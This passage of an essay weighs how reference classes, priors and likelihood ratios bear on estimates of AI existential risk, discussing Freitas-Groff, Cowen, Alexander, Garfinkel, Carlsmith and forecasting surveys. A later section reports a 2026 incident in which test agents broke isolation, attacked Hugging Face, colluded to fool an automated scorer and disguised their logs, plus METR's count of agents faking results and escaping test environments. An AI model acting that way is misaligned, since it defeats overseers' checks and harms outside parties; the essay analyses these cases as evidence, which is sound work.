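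Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the first class and the next most to the second. He thought product defects told him little, since the 58.5% is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, and a recall is a long way from a catastrophe. He trusted a class built from accidents with existing AI systems even less, because so few had killed anyone that no statistical curve fitted them. (That class also contains a slip. Its geometric mean is 0.139%, although the largest figure in it is 0.104%.)

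The species class has the widest range, mostly because the result depends on how many species the extinctions are averaged over. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans reached them, as did 67% of megafauna genera. But humans are only one of eight living great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has driven anything to extinction. If the class is great apes, the average species wiped out 6.25% of megafauna species, and if it is primates, of which there are about 450 species, the average falls to 0.11%. He included all three versions.

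Which version is right depends on what made humans dangerous. If being somewhat cleverer than other animals is enough, the harmless apes are relevant and 50% is too high. If the danger began with language and technology, humans are the only relevant case, and dividing by eight makes the estimate too low. Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate.

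We must also choose which victims to compare humans with. The projected loss over the next century is 16% of all mammal species, compared with 50% for the megafauna. Humans are large, but they are also numerous and live almost everywhere, which makes them more like rats than mammoths.

### Nine inventions that killed nobody, or eighty-one

For inventions, Freitas-Groff counted past technologies that someone at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so he used the succession formula with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives a probability of 1/(2*n* + 2) after *n* safe inventions. He counted in three ways, by treating each kind of invention as a single case, by counting inventions separately, and by estimating the number from the share of today's emerging technologies that look threatening. His results imply counts of about 9, 81 and 7, respectively.

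The next table applies the same counts to a prior that starts at 1 in 1,000, with one virtual success.

| Safe inventions counted | Chance for the next one, starting at 50% | Starting at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.3% | 0.099% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 0.099% |
| 81 | 0.6% | 0.093% |

The middle column depends heavily on the count, which is a judgment about what would have frightened people centuries ago. The record hardly affects the last column. The chance that nine inventions all prove safe is 63% if each has a 5% chance of killing everyone and 99% if each has a 0.1% chance, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.6. So the 5% comes mostly from the Jeffreys prior, which starts at 50% before any inventions are counted.

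Freitas-Groff says that these estimates depend heavily on the prior, and he correctly suggests treating them as something like an upper bound. Quoting the 3.9% average as the historical rate at which dangerous inventions cause extinction is a mistake, because that rate is zero.

### Two averages of the same figures

In his summary, the arithmetic mean for the species class is about 13 times the geometric mean, though a later table gives 8.2% and 0.9%. Across all the classes together, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred despite using the same data and weights.

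If each weight is the probability that its class gives the right chance of AI catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is the correct way to combine the classes' estimates, as it was for whole models of AI risk.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny figures that nobody can check. Suppose two classes have equal weight, and one gives 10% while the other gives 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.1%. If someone revises the smaller figure to 0.00001%, the arithmetic mean stays at 5% but the geometric mean falls to 0.01%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next smallest figure in the class. This is a sensible fix, but it makes the result depend on that next smallest figure.

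The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because it depends mostly on a few high entries. The weight given to the megafauna therefore matters much more than whether the risk from gamma-ray bursts is one in a million or one in a billion.

### Asking about control instead of extinction

Freitas-Groff also asked how much of the world's resources a newly powerful group tends to end up with. Humans, for example, use about half of the world's land, and corporations hold more than half of global assets. From evidence like this, he estimated the share of present human resources that AI would control. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%, much higher than his estimates for extinction.

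Existential risk includes a permanent loss of control as well as extinction, so he expects the risk to lie between the two sets of figures. But control by AI need not be a catastrophe, since people could willingly hand over a lot of work and be glad they did. An estimator can't use a class of past takeovers to distinguish that case from a catastrophic one, and so has to specify the outcome before choosing a class.

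### Tyler Cowen and the starship

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Tyler Cowen points out that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He thinks the right response to AI is "radical agnosticism", with every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. Scott Alexander's charge that Cowen committed the safe uncertainty fallacy makes this argument sound sillier than it is.

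He also has a reason to distrust long arguments for doom in particular. It is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will adapt and hold together. Someone who thinks about the future from scratch will therefore become more pessimistic the longer they reason, whether or not there is any danger.

That is a good point about likelihood ratios. Suppose, for illustration, that clever people would come up with a persuasive case for doom 90% of the time if AI were going to kill everyone, and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing such a case should then raise Ben's probability of doom only from 30% to about 32.5%, and Anna's from 1% to about 1.1%. But Ben is still at 32.5%, so this reasoning can't explain why Cowen starts so low. Cowen's examples suggest that he starts from a class of past inventions, including fire and the printing press.

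Alexander's starship example is most effective against the argument that human extinction has a very low base rate, so anyone predicting it needs strong evidence. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he asks what the base rate is for hundred-mile alien starships approaching the Earth. There isn't one, because this has never happened, but nobody would find that reassuring. Humanity's long record of survival wouldn't be reassuring either, since the ship is a new danger.

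The example proves less about AI than it seems to, though. We would fear the ship because we would infer from its size that its builders are far more powerful than we are, and we have some idea of what powerful newcomers do to the people they find, so we are using a reference class. A reader who finds the comparison with AI apt has already accepted that AI is more like a powerful newcomer than like a printing press, which is what the two men disagree about.

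Cowen anticipates a similar objection, that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and AI at least brings some benefit. This may be a good reason to go ahead with AI, but it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. A passenger who must fly still wants to know the chance of a crash, since it determines how much to spend on parachutes. Cowen seems to accept some of this, as he supports alignment work and has funded some of it.

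Alexander reasonably complains that "distant possibility" could mean 33% or 1%, and that without a number nobody can tell what Cowen is claiming. But he gives no derivation for his own 33% beyond having thought about the question a lot, so readers can't check it either. Cowen replied, and according to *Open Thread 270* (2023), part of the discussion was about whether Alexander had misunderstood him.

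### Reference class tennis

Someone who wants a low estimate of the risk can argue that people have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. Alexander counters that about a dozen times, a humanlike species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the base rate is about 100%. People on the discussion forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against taking part in it.

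Small samples don't justify estimates of 0% or 100%. Under the Jeffreys prior, if none of a hundred past inventions killed everyone, the next one has a 0.5% chance of doing so. If all twelve past cases in a sample ended in replacement, the chance that the next one will is 96%. The two estimates still differ by a factor of nearly 200.

Both classes need correction. A species that gradually evolved into its successor was not killed by it in the relevant sense, and Freitas-Groff leaves such cases out. Alexander offered his class only to show how easy it is to find a rival class, so the problem doesn't weaken his argument, but nobody should adopt the 96% figure.

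Whether past inventions are a good comparison for AI depends on why they have been safe. A commenter called Sol3:2, replying to a post by Lauro Langosco, narrows the class to technologies that people build for economic benefit, nearly all of which turned out somewhere between tolerable and very good. This excludes nuclear bombs, because their makers designed them to kill. The commenter argues that companies want to sell things that work, so they have a strong incentive to make AI safe too. *Wizards and prophets of AI* gives the main reason to doubt that AI will follow the same pattern. People have so far been mastering nature, which is indifferent to them, whereas a rogue AI could make plans of its own. Engineers fixed the steam engine over many decades, and it could not resist their changes as a rogue AI might.

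Alexander concludes that thinking in base rates is just as hard as thinking about AI in any other way. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects every reference class for AI. Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and because the exercise shows which class someone must accept to reach a given number. His data also show how to do more than swap one class for another. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of the megafauna in Australia and the Americas, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had long lived alongside them or their ancestors. Humans were equally intelligent in both cases. If that comparison is sound, a sudden arrival made extinction several times more likely, and someone who expects AI to improve slowly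 enough for people to adapt has a reason to prefer the lower figures.

### People who start low and people who start high

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thinks that much of the disagreement about AI comes from people's different priors. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he describes people who ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. Their question assumes a prior near 50%, which evidence would have to lower. Others, including Garfinkel and Cowen, start with a low probability and need arguments to raise it. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen says that the worriers need to make a more convincing case.

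Raising a probability from 1% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, and lowering it from 50% to 1% takes equally strong evidence in the other direction. If nobody has evidence that strong, each group can read every available argument, find it suggestive but far from decisive, and conclude that the other side has failed to meet its burden of proof.

Garfinkel also explains why people remain worried about the risks they understand least. A player might face two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being one that always pays and a 90% chance of being one that never pays. The player can't see the payouts. The first machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer, who will most likely say that it never pays. The second has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%. If the manufacturer says the first machine never pays, the player should favor the second, despite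 having learned nothing good about it.

In this analogy, a payout is a catastrophe. Climate change is like the first machine, because researchers have records of past warming and models that have been tested. Misaligned AI is like the second. Garfinkel says it is reasonable for this reason to worry more about AI than about climate change, while expecting that a better-informed observer would probably find the worry excessive. Better information has a 90% chance of lowering the estimate and a 10% chance of raising it a great deal, and these possibilities average out to 10%.

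The model explains why an estimate doesn't change, but it doesn't justify starting at 10%. One commenter objected that many ideas briefly seem like threats to human survival. If 99 in 100 of them deserve a 1% estimate after a closer look, and the other one is certain to kill everyone, the starting estimate should be about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible threats, and that he would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybees. He thinks 10% would have been reasonable for someone who first heard about overpopulation in the 1960s, when many serious people feared it, although it turned out not to be a major risk.

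Another commenter thought 50% might be a reasonable prior for any technology more powerful than humans. The argument about the prior then became an argument about whether to class AI with "threats that experts once took seriously" or "things more powerful than us".

### Uncertain details and a predictable outcome

Cowen treats unpredictability as a reason to doubt predictions of doom. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, replies that whether it is such a reason depends on what happens by default. Flying is safe by default, since an accident usually takes several separate failures. But a new computer program fails by default because any one of several bugs is enough to crash it, so not understanding the program is no reason to expect it to run.

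People can also be right about an outcome and wrong about how it comes about. In February 2020, some forecasters were about 90% sure that Covid would be a disaster. It was, though they got many of the details wrong. This is a gap in Cowen's argument, since every specific scenario can be unlikely even when most of them lead to the same outcome.

Langosco adds that if one starts from the tiny extinction risk of an ordinary new technology, 90% is not much harder to reach than 30%. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of about 4,300, and going from 30% to 90% takes only another factor of 21, so anyone who has moved from that starting point to 30% has already put a lot of trust in arguments specific to AI.

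But choosing between the two defaults is reference class tennis again, with airliners on one side and untested software on the other. Langosco says he isn't trying to show which default applies to AI. Also, a program that crashes usually does little harm, so the programmer can fix it and try again. For AI to fail catastrophically by default, an early failure would have to be one that people can't recover from.

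A commenter called titotal split doom into four steps: people build the AI, it rebels, it defeats us, and it then kills or enslaves everyone. To be 90% sure of the whole chain, one must be about 97% sure of each step given the ones before. Langosco accepted the arithmetic. Titotal thinks it vastly unlikely that a rebelling AI would win. Langosco thinks it would almost certainly win if it were far more capable than humanity, and is least sure whether anyone will build such a system in the next 30 years or so. Evidence could help with this disagreement, which they would not have found by arguing about whether the future is predictable.

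### Writing the classes down

An estimator should list every reference class that a reasonable critic might propose, including those that lead to an unwelcome estimate. For each class, the estimator should identify the feature that produced its frequency of catastrophe and state whether AI shares that feature.

| Class | What AI shares with it | What AI may lack | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
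| Past inventions | People build it to be useful and want it to work | Time to correct mistakes after they appear | 0.1% to 6% |
| Known extinction threats | It would have to kill people everywhere | AI could pursue people deliberately, unlike an asteroid | At most 0.056% |
| Newly dominant species | It could outcompete those already here | Nobody designed the species or could test it first | 0.1% to 67% |

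The next step is to work out the weights behind an estimate. Suppose Anna and Ben both divide their weight between two figures: 50%, the share of megafauna species that died out after humans arrived, and 0.1%, the figure for a new invention. Anna's estimate of 1% then means she puts about 2% of her weight on the megafauna figure. Ben's 30% requires 60%, and Alexander's 33% requires 66%. Anna and Ben can then argue about whether humans facing AI are like megafauna facing human hunters, which is a better question than whether 30% sounds too high.

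If they replace the 50% with the great-ape version, 6.25%, Anna needs a weight of about 15%, and Ben can't reach 30% with any weight. Someone who says 90% can't reach that estimate with any weight either, even using the highest figure in the species class. Estimates like these have to rest on evidence about AI itself, and people who hold them should say how strong they think that evidence is. Reaching 33% takes a likelihood ratio of about 13 from Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean of 3.75%, and about 1,500 from his geometric mean of 0.03%.

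The estimator must also avoid counting the same fact twice. If Ben gives the species class a high weight because AI systems can pursue goals, he can't also multiply his odds to account for that ability.

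## Deciding what present evidence about AI can change

Anna puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at 1%, and Ben puts it at 30%. No such catastrophe has happened, so neither has direct evidence. But AI systems, unlike the alien starship, already exist, so people can observe how companies train them, what they can do and how they fail. Whether these observations should change Anna's and Ben's estimates depends on whether any of them is much more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. If the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is near 1 for every observation, both estimates should barely change.

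### The case that the evidence hardly counts

The skeptical essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* claims that there is little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about AI risk in either direction. A February 2026 post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues more fully for a similar view. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give about the same number from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits make the estimates converge. The post argues that the chance of AI catastrophe is not canonical, and that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not make it canonical.

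The post contrasts two pictures of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die anyway if we do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, replied with a mocking parable in which AGI is an incoming asteroid and Bostrom reasons like a member of a cult. Suppose someone builds a model of the future from each picture, one ending well and the other in extinction. Both models fit everything that has happened in AI so far, and both would fit another year without a disaster. The likelihood ratio between them is about 1, so this evidence leaves the prior odds almost unchanged and the risk only partially identified.

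(Bostrom and Yudkowsky are an awkward example. As the author admits in a footnote, Bostrom doesn't claim to know the risk. He works out what to do for every value from 1% to 99%.)

Averaging over many models doesn't solve the problem, according to the author, because a framework makes some futures short to describe and others long, as the programming language does in a simplicity prior. Suppose one group of models puts the risk at 50% and another puts it at 1%. If the framework makes the high-risk models five bits shorter, they start out 32 times more probable, and the average risk is 48.5%. If it makes the low-risk models five bits shorter instead, the average is 2.5%. Evidence that favored the high-risk models by 1,000 to 1 would raise that 2.5% to about 48%, but the author expects no such evidence.

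The same news can also move people with different frameworks in opposite directions. If a new AI model found a huge number of unknown security flaws in software, someone with Yudkowsky's picture would see capabilities growing faster than our ability to control them, and raise their estimate of existential risk. Someone with Bostrom's might see a warning that will prompt regulators to act before AGI arrives, and lower theirs. If a lot of the news is like this, the gap between their estimates will fluctuate rather than steadily shrink.

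The author also objects to the phrase "permanent loss of humanity's potential". People might still recover from a collapse, however long it has lasted, so no finite stretch of history can show that the loss was permanent. This is correct, and a good reason to estimate the probability of an event with a deadline, such as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That event leaves out some catastrophes people care about, but forecasters can at least tell whether it has happened.

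### The moon-sized meteor

A commenter on the post imagined a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading for them. They know enough physics to conclude that they are in trouble, even without a record of earlier impacts. The commenter thought AI was similar. The everyday world is full of evidence about algorithms, economies and governments, and people who argue about AI risk appeal to it constantly. A perfect reasoner could even simulate a million civilizations building superintelligence and see what happened.

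The post's author answered that the inhabitants already agree about the mechanism, so each new sighting of the meteor distinguishes between its possible paths. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism, and even plentiful evidence won't settle the disagreement unless it is more probable under one mechanism than another. Unlimited computing power would let people work out what each model implies, but not which model is true.

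The author is right that evidence has to distinguish between rival models, but assumes that those models predict the same observations, which is the point in dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that they were mostly about causes and forecasts, and less about moral conflict. Podcast guests are an unrepresentative sample, but people who disagree about causes usually expect different observations at some point before the final outcome.

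### What a model pays for fitting afterwards

A model can fit the record because it predicted the record, or because someone adjusted the model afterward to match. The post treats these cases alike.

Suppose AI could have developed in 16 different ways over the past five years. Five years ago, Ben's model gave a 50% chance to the way it did develop, while Anna's gave each way a 1/16 chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8 to 1 in favor of Ben's model. Anna now writes a new version of her model that predicts exactly what happened. But she could have written 16 such versions, one for each way, and five years ago she had no reason to prefer this one. The new version should therefore get only a sixteenth of her model's prior, so the evidence still favors Ben's model by 8 to 1.

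The simplicity prior applies the same penalty, since picking one version out of 16 takes four extra bits. So if a model had to be patched to fit the record, the evidence has already counted against it through its prior, even though the likelihood ratio between it and a model that fits equally well is 1.

People who worry about AI must also accept evidence that lowers their estimates of the risk. Carlsmith recalls someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. This is inconsistent, because if an observation would raise an estimate, failing to make it must lower the estimate at least a little.

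A successful forecast is evidence only for the part of the model that produced it. A machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki's page *Forecasting Research Institute* says that, in a 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to AI advances that later occurred, while forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave them 9.7%. If those figures are right, the experts better understood the speed of AI progress. But Anna can accept their view of that speed and still think that rapidly advancing AI will be safe. The post is right that the record so far has tested beliefs about progress much more than beliefs about catastrophe.

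Its argument about opposite reactions is weaker. Someone who lowers their estimate because they expect security flaws to prompt regulators to act has made a prediction, and if regulators still haven't acted in three years, they should reverse the reduction. The author also measures disagreement by the gap in odds, which for Anna and Ben never closes, even when shared evidence takes both of them to 99%. A persistent gap in odds therefore doesn't rule out eventual agreement, as long as they get enough evidence that they interpret the same way alongside the news that they interpret differently.

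### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for the safety organization Redwood Research.

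Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer, though the obvious guess was that they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. So they worked together on ways to fool it, and some tried to disguise the records of their actions.

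The incident was fairly probable if a catastrophe is coming from AI systems that pursue their own ends against their makers' wishes. But it could easily happen in a safe world too. Companies train agents hard on automatically scored tasks, which would teach them to cheat, and engineers often make things safe by discovering faults early. A commenter on Cotra's account of the incident suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, using communication and concealment to do so.

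Cotra takes the attack much more seriously in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had not expected several things, including the number of agents, their efforts to manipulate logs, and their willingness to fail their own tasks to help the group. Compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, she says, the attack feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thinks the best agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. She also says that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky.

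Sentinel (2026), a group that forecasts global risks, noted that developers and testers had seen this kind of cheating before, but that its scale also surprised many of the group's forecasters. Evidence can be surprising without having a high likelihood ratio, though. An event with a 2% chance under both hypotheses is surprising, but it shouldn't change anyone's view of which hypothesis is true.

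Suppose an incident this serious had a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2026 if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises Anna's estimate from 1% to about 3% and Ben's from 30% to 56%. To get past 90%, Anna would need a combined ratio of about 890, or seven independent observations as strong as this one. Ben would need a combined ratio of 21, or three such observations. If 2026 had passed without such an incident, the ratio would have been 70 to 90, and Ben should have lowered his estimate to 25%.

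The finding about motive needs its own ratio. The agents tried to defeat a check on their behavior, which is worrying because developers depend on such checks, but it is less worrying that they did it for a passing score and not for power. Someone who thinks these two considerations roughly cancel should leave the ratio at 3.

### From an alignment failure to a catastrophe

But the break-in is evidence about how AI systems behave, and a catastrophe requires more than bad behavior. Suppose Ben's 30% comes from a 60% chance that alignment is hard and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is. Anna's 1% comes from a 10% chance that it is hard and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. Both think there will be no catastrophe if alignment is easy. They agree that the break-in was three times as probable if alignment is hard as if it is easy.

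Ben's chance that alignment is hard rises from 60% to 82%, which takes his estimate of catastrophe from 30% to 41%. Anna's chance that it is hard rises from 10% to 25%, which takes her estimate of catastrophe to 2.5%. Ben's estimate moves much less than it did when the ratio of 3 applied directly to catastrophe. Even proof that alignment is hard would raise his estimate only to 50% and hers to 10%. To go higher, they would need evidence about what happens next, such as whether companies would notice the problem in time or whether people could stop an AI that was trying to take control.

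Evidence about the speed of AI progress is limited in the same way. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, a month before the break-in. Assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid progress, the median was 10%. Someone who adopted both figures and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the risk at 6%. Becoming certain that progress would be rapid would raise their estimate to 10%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

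The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a forecast of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI could complete 80% of the time. In the spring the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result should make people more confident of rapid progress, but estimates of whether such progress would lead to catastrophe still depend mostly on judgment.

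### Reassuring news

Some forecasters in the June survey took Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Someone else could just as well be reassured that a company had put caution ahead of a product. People who draw opposite conclusions from this news have often considered only one of its two parts, the model's existence or the decision to hold it back. Suppose a model that dangerous in 2026 is 1.5 times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and holding it back, given that it exists, is only 0.6 times as probable. The combined ratio is then 0.9, so the news as a whole slightly lowers the odds of catastrophe.

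On 12 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This is some evidence that governments will act, though the order came after the models' release. The evidence affects Ben more than Anna if his worry depends on nobody intervening.

Developers also produce reassuring evidence. If a company tests its new model and rates the risk from misalignment as low, it would probably have done so even in a world headed for catastrophe, because the model that causes it may be several generations away and the company wants to sell this one. It is better evidence if a company sets AI systems to work on alignment research and they fix a known failure, because they might have failed. But they can only fix failures that somebody can measure, and an AI that can do this research can probably also help build more powerful AI.

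The table gives invented probabilities for these cases and applies each result separately to Anna's 1% and Ben's 30%.

| Observation | Chance if a catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rates its new model low-risk | 85% | 95% | 0.9% | 28% |
| Company gives it a worse rating | 15% | 5% | 2.9% | 56% |
| AI researchers fix the failure | 40% | 60% | 0.7% | 22% |
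| They don't fix it | 60% | 40% | 1.5% | 39% |

The "low" rating should change risk estimates very little, since almost everyone expected it. A bad rating would change them much more, because a company has a strong incentive not to publish one.

### Forty-four incidents and one cause

METR has recorded 44 cases of leading companies' AI agents faking their results, escaping their test environments or doing things their users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Multiplying a separate ratio for each case is valid only if the cases are independent under each hypothesis. If they were, and each had a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio would be about 3,000, and Anna should go from 1% to 97%.

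This would be correct only if the incidents were independent, and they almost certainly aren't. Suppose a single flaw in how all the big companies train their agents causes all of these incidents, and there would be none without it. If the flaw has a 90% chance of existing in a world headed for catastrophe and a 30% chance in a safe one, the first incident has a ratio of 3. That incident shows that the flaw exists, so the other 43 are equally likely in either world. The combined ratio is therefore still 3, and Anna's estimate is still about 3%.

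The incidents probably have between one and 44 separate causes. How much evidence each new incident adds depends on how probable it was under each hypothesis, given all the earlier ones. The number of incidents also goes up when companies run more agents and when people look harder. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, which would help show how many separate causes there are. Until somebody finds out, it is safer to treat a run of similar incidents as one observation, with perhaps slightly more weight if they come from developers that don't share training methods.

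The same caution applies to the break-in and Cotra's reaction to it. Anyone who raises their estimate because of the break-in, and raises it again because an expert was alarmed by it, has counted most of the evidence twice.

### Counting tomorrow's worry today

Carlsmith noticed that many people who hadn't been worried about AI became worried after using GPT-4. That makes sense if GPT-4 surprised them. But people who had expected AI to improve, and expected to be frightened when it did, should have been frightened already.

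He gives an example using GPT-6, which had not yet been released. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they imagine the frightening GPT-6 only vaguely, they might guess that seeing it would raise their estimate only to 20%, and so arrive at 18% today. When GPT-6 turns out to be as smart as they expected, they jump to 50%. They have learned very little that they didn't already expect, so their mistake was the earlier estimate of 18%.

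Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. His original 5% estimate assumed a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by 2070, which implied a risk of about 8% once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than an 8% risk would suggest.

The rule allows people to expect that their estimate will probably move in a particular direction. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. Further along, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. Your estimate should still be 8% now, because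 there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero. In the same way, someone who thinks AGI is likely, and probably safe, can expect to become more worried as it gets closer.

But the rise can't be both large and likely. Today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If Anna has a 50% chance of reaching 10%, that alone contributes 5 percentage points to the average, so she can't be at 1% now. In general, the chance that an estimate ever grows by a factor of *x* is at most 1/*x*. Anna can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, and about a 1% chance of ever reaching 90%. Ben can have at most a one in three chance of reaching 90%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

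All of this assumes that the later estimate is better. Someone afraid of flying knows that they will expect a crash once they are on board, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self's estimates about AI because he will have seen more of it by then. That seems reasonable if his estimate changes because of evidence about what AI systems can do, but less so if it changes because of the mood in a week when everyone is talking about a break-in.

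If the break-in moved Anna from 1% to 10%, she implicitly gave it a ratio of 11, which means treating it as 11 times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. She should ask whether she believes that. If she doesn't, either she overreacted to the news or her 1% was too low to begin with.

### Whether forecasters moved

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October. The 169 forecasters were experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The organizers paid them to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, according to a summary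 that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller group with more time to talk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks in the spring of 2023 during which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't read the same material, argued online and held video calls. By the end they could summarize each other's arguments well, but most of the gap between their estimates remained. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the worried group, and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. The worried group's odds fell from about 330 times the skeptics' to about 210 times, and many participants said the arguments weren't what had moved them. The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much experts in general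 disagree.

The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. On average, the answer to one of the best questions they found should close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so further progress towards it wouldn't greatly surprise either. The worried participants cared most about questions on alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. These results partly support the non-canonical argument, since most near-term news did have a ratio near 1 for these people. But if the skeptics think an alarming result is very unlikely, it adds little to the average, even though it could change their views a lot if it happened.

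The two groups also disagreed less about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over that period, and the skeptics gave 30%. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about how fast things happen after AI becomes powerful, and present systems provide little evidence about that.

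In newer surveys, forecasts of how much AI will matter have shifted somewhat. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked the same people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Still, 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer.

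It is harder to tell whether they have become more afraid. The 2% and 10% from June 2026 are both below the 12% that experts gave in 2022 for a similar catastrophe. But the later panel had different members and answered under assumptions about progress, so this isn't good evidence that anyone became less afraid. Both groups in the 2026 survey thought a smaller disaster was likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The survey closed before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't show how that affected forecasts.

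### Signs to agree on in advance

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* suggests a solution, which is for rival camps to agree in advance on what would count as a precursor to catastrophe. For example, they might agree that an AI catastrophe could only come after an AI system had illegally acquired $100 million of computing resources on its own. They must also agree on whether the precursor would raise or lower their probability estimates, or they will argue about that afterwards.

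Even if people agree that a precursor should raise their estimates of the risk, it is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely in safe futures. Suppose Anna and Ben accept that this theft would have to come before any catastrophe, but Anna thinks it would also happen in half of all safe futures. Its likelihood ratio for her is then at most 2, so seeing it would raise her estimate from 1% to at most about 2%.

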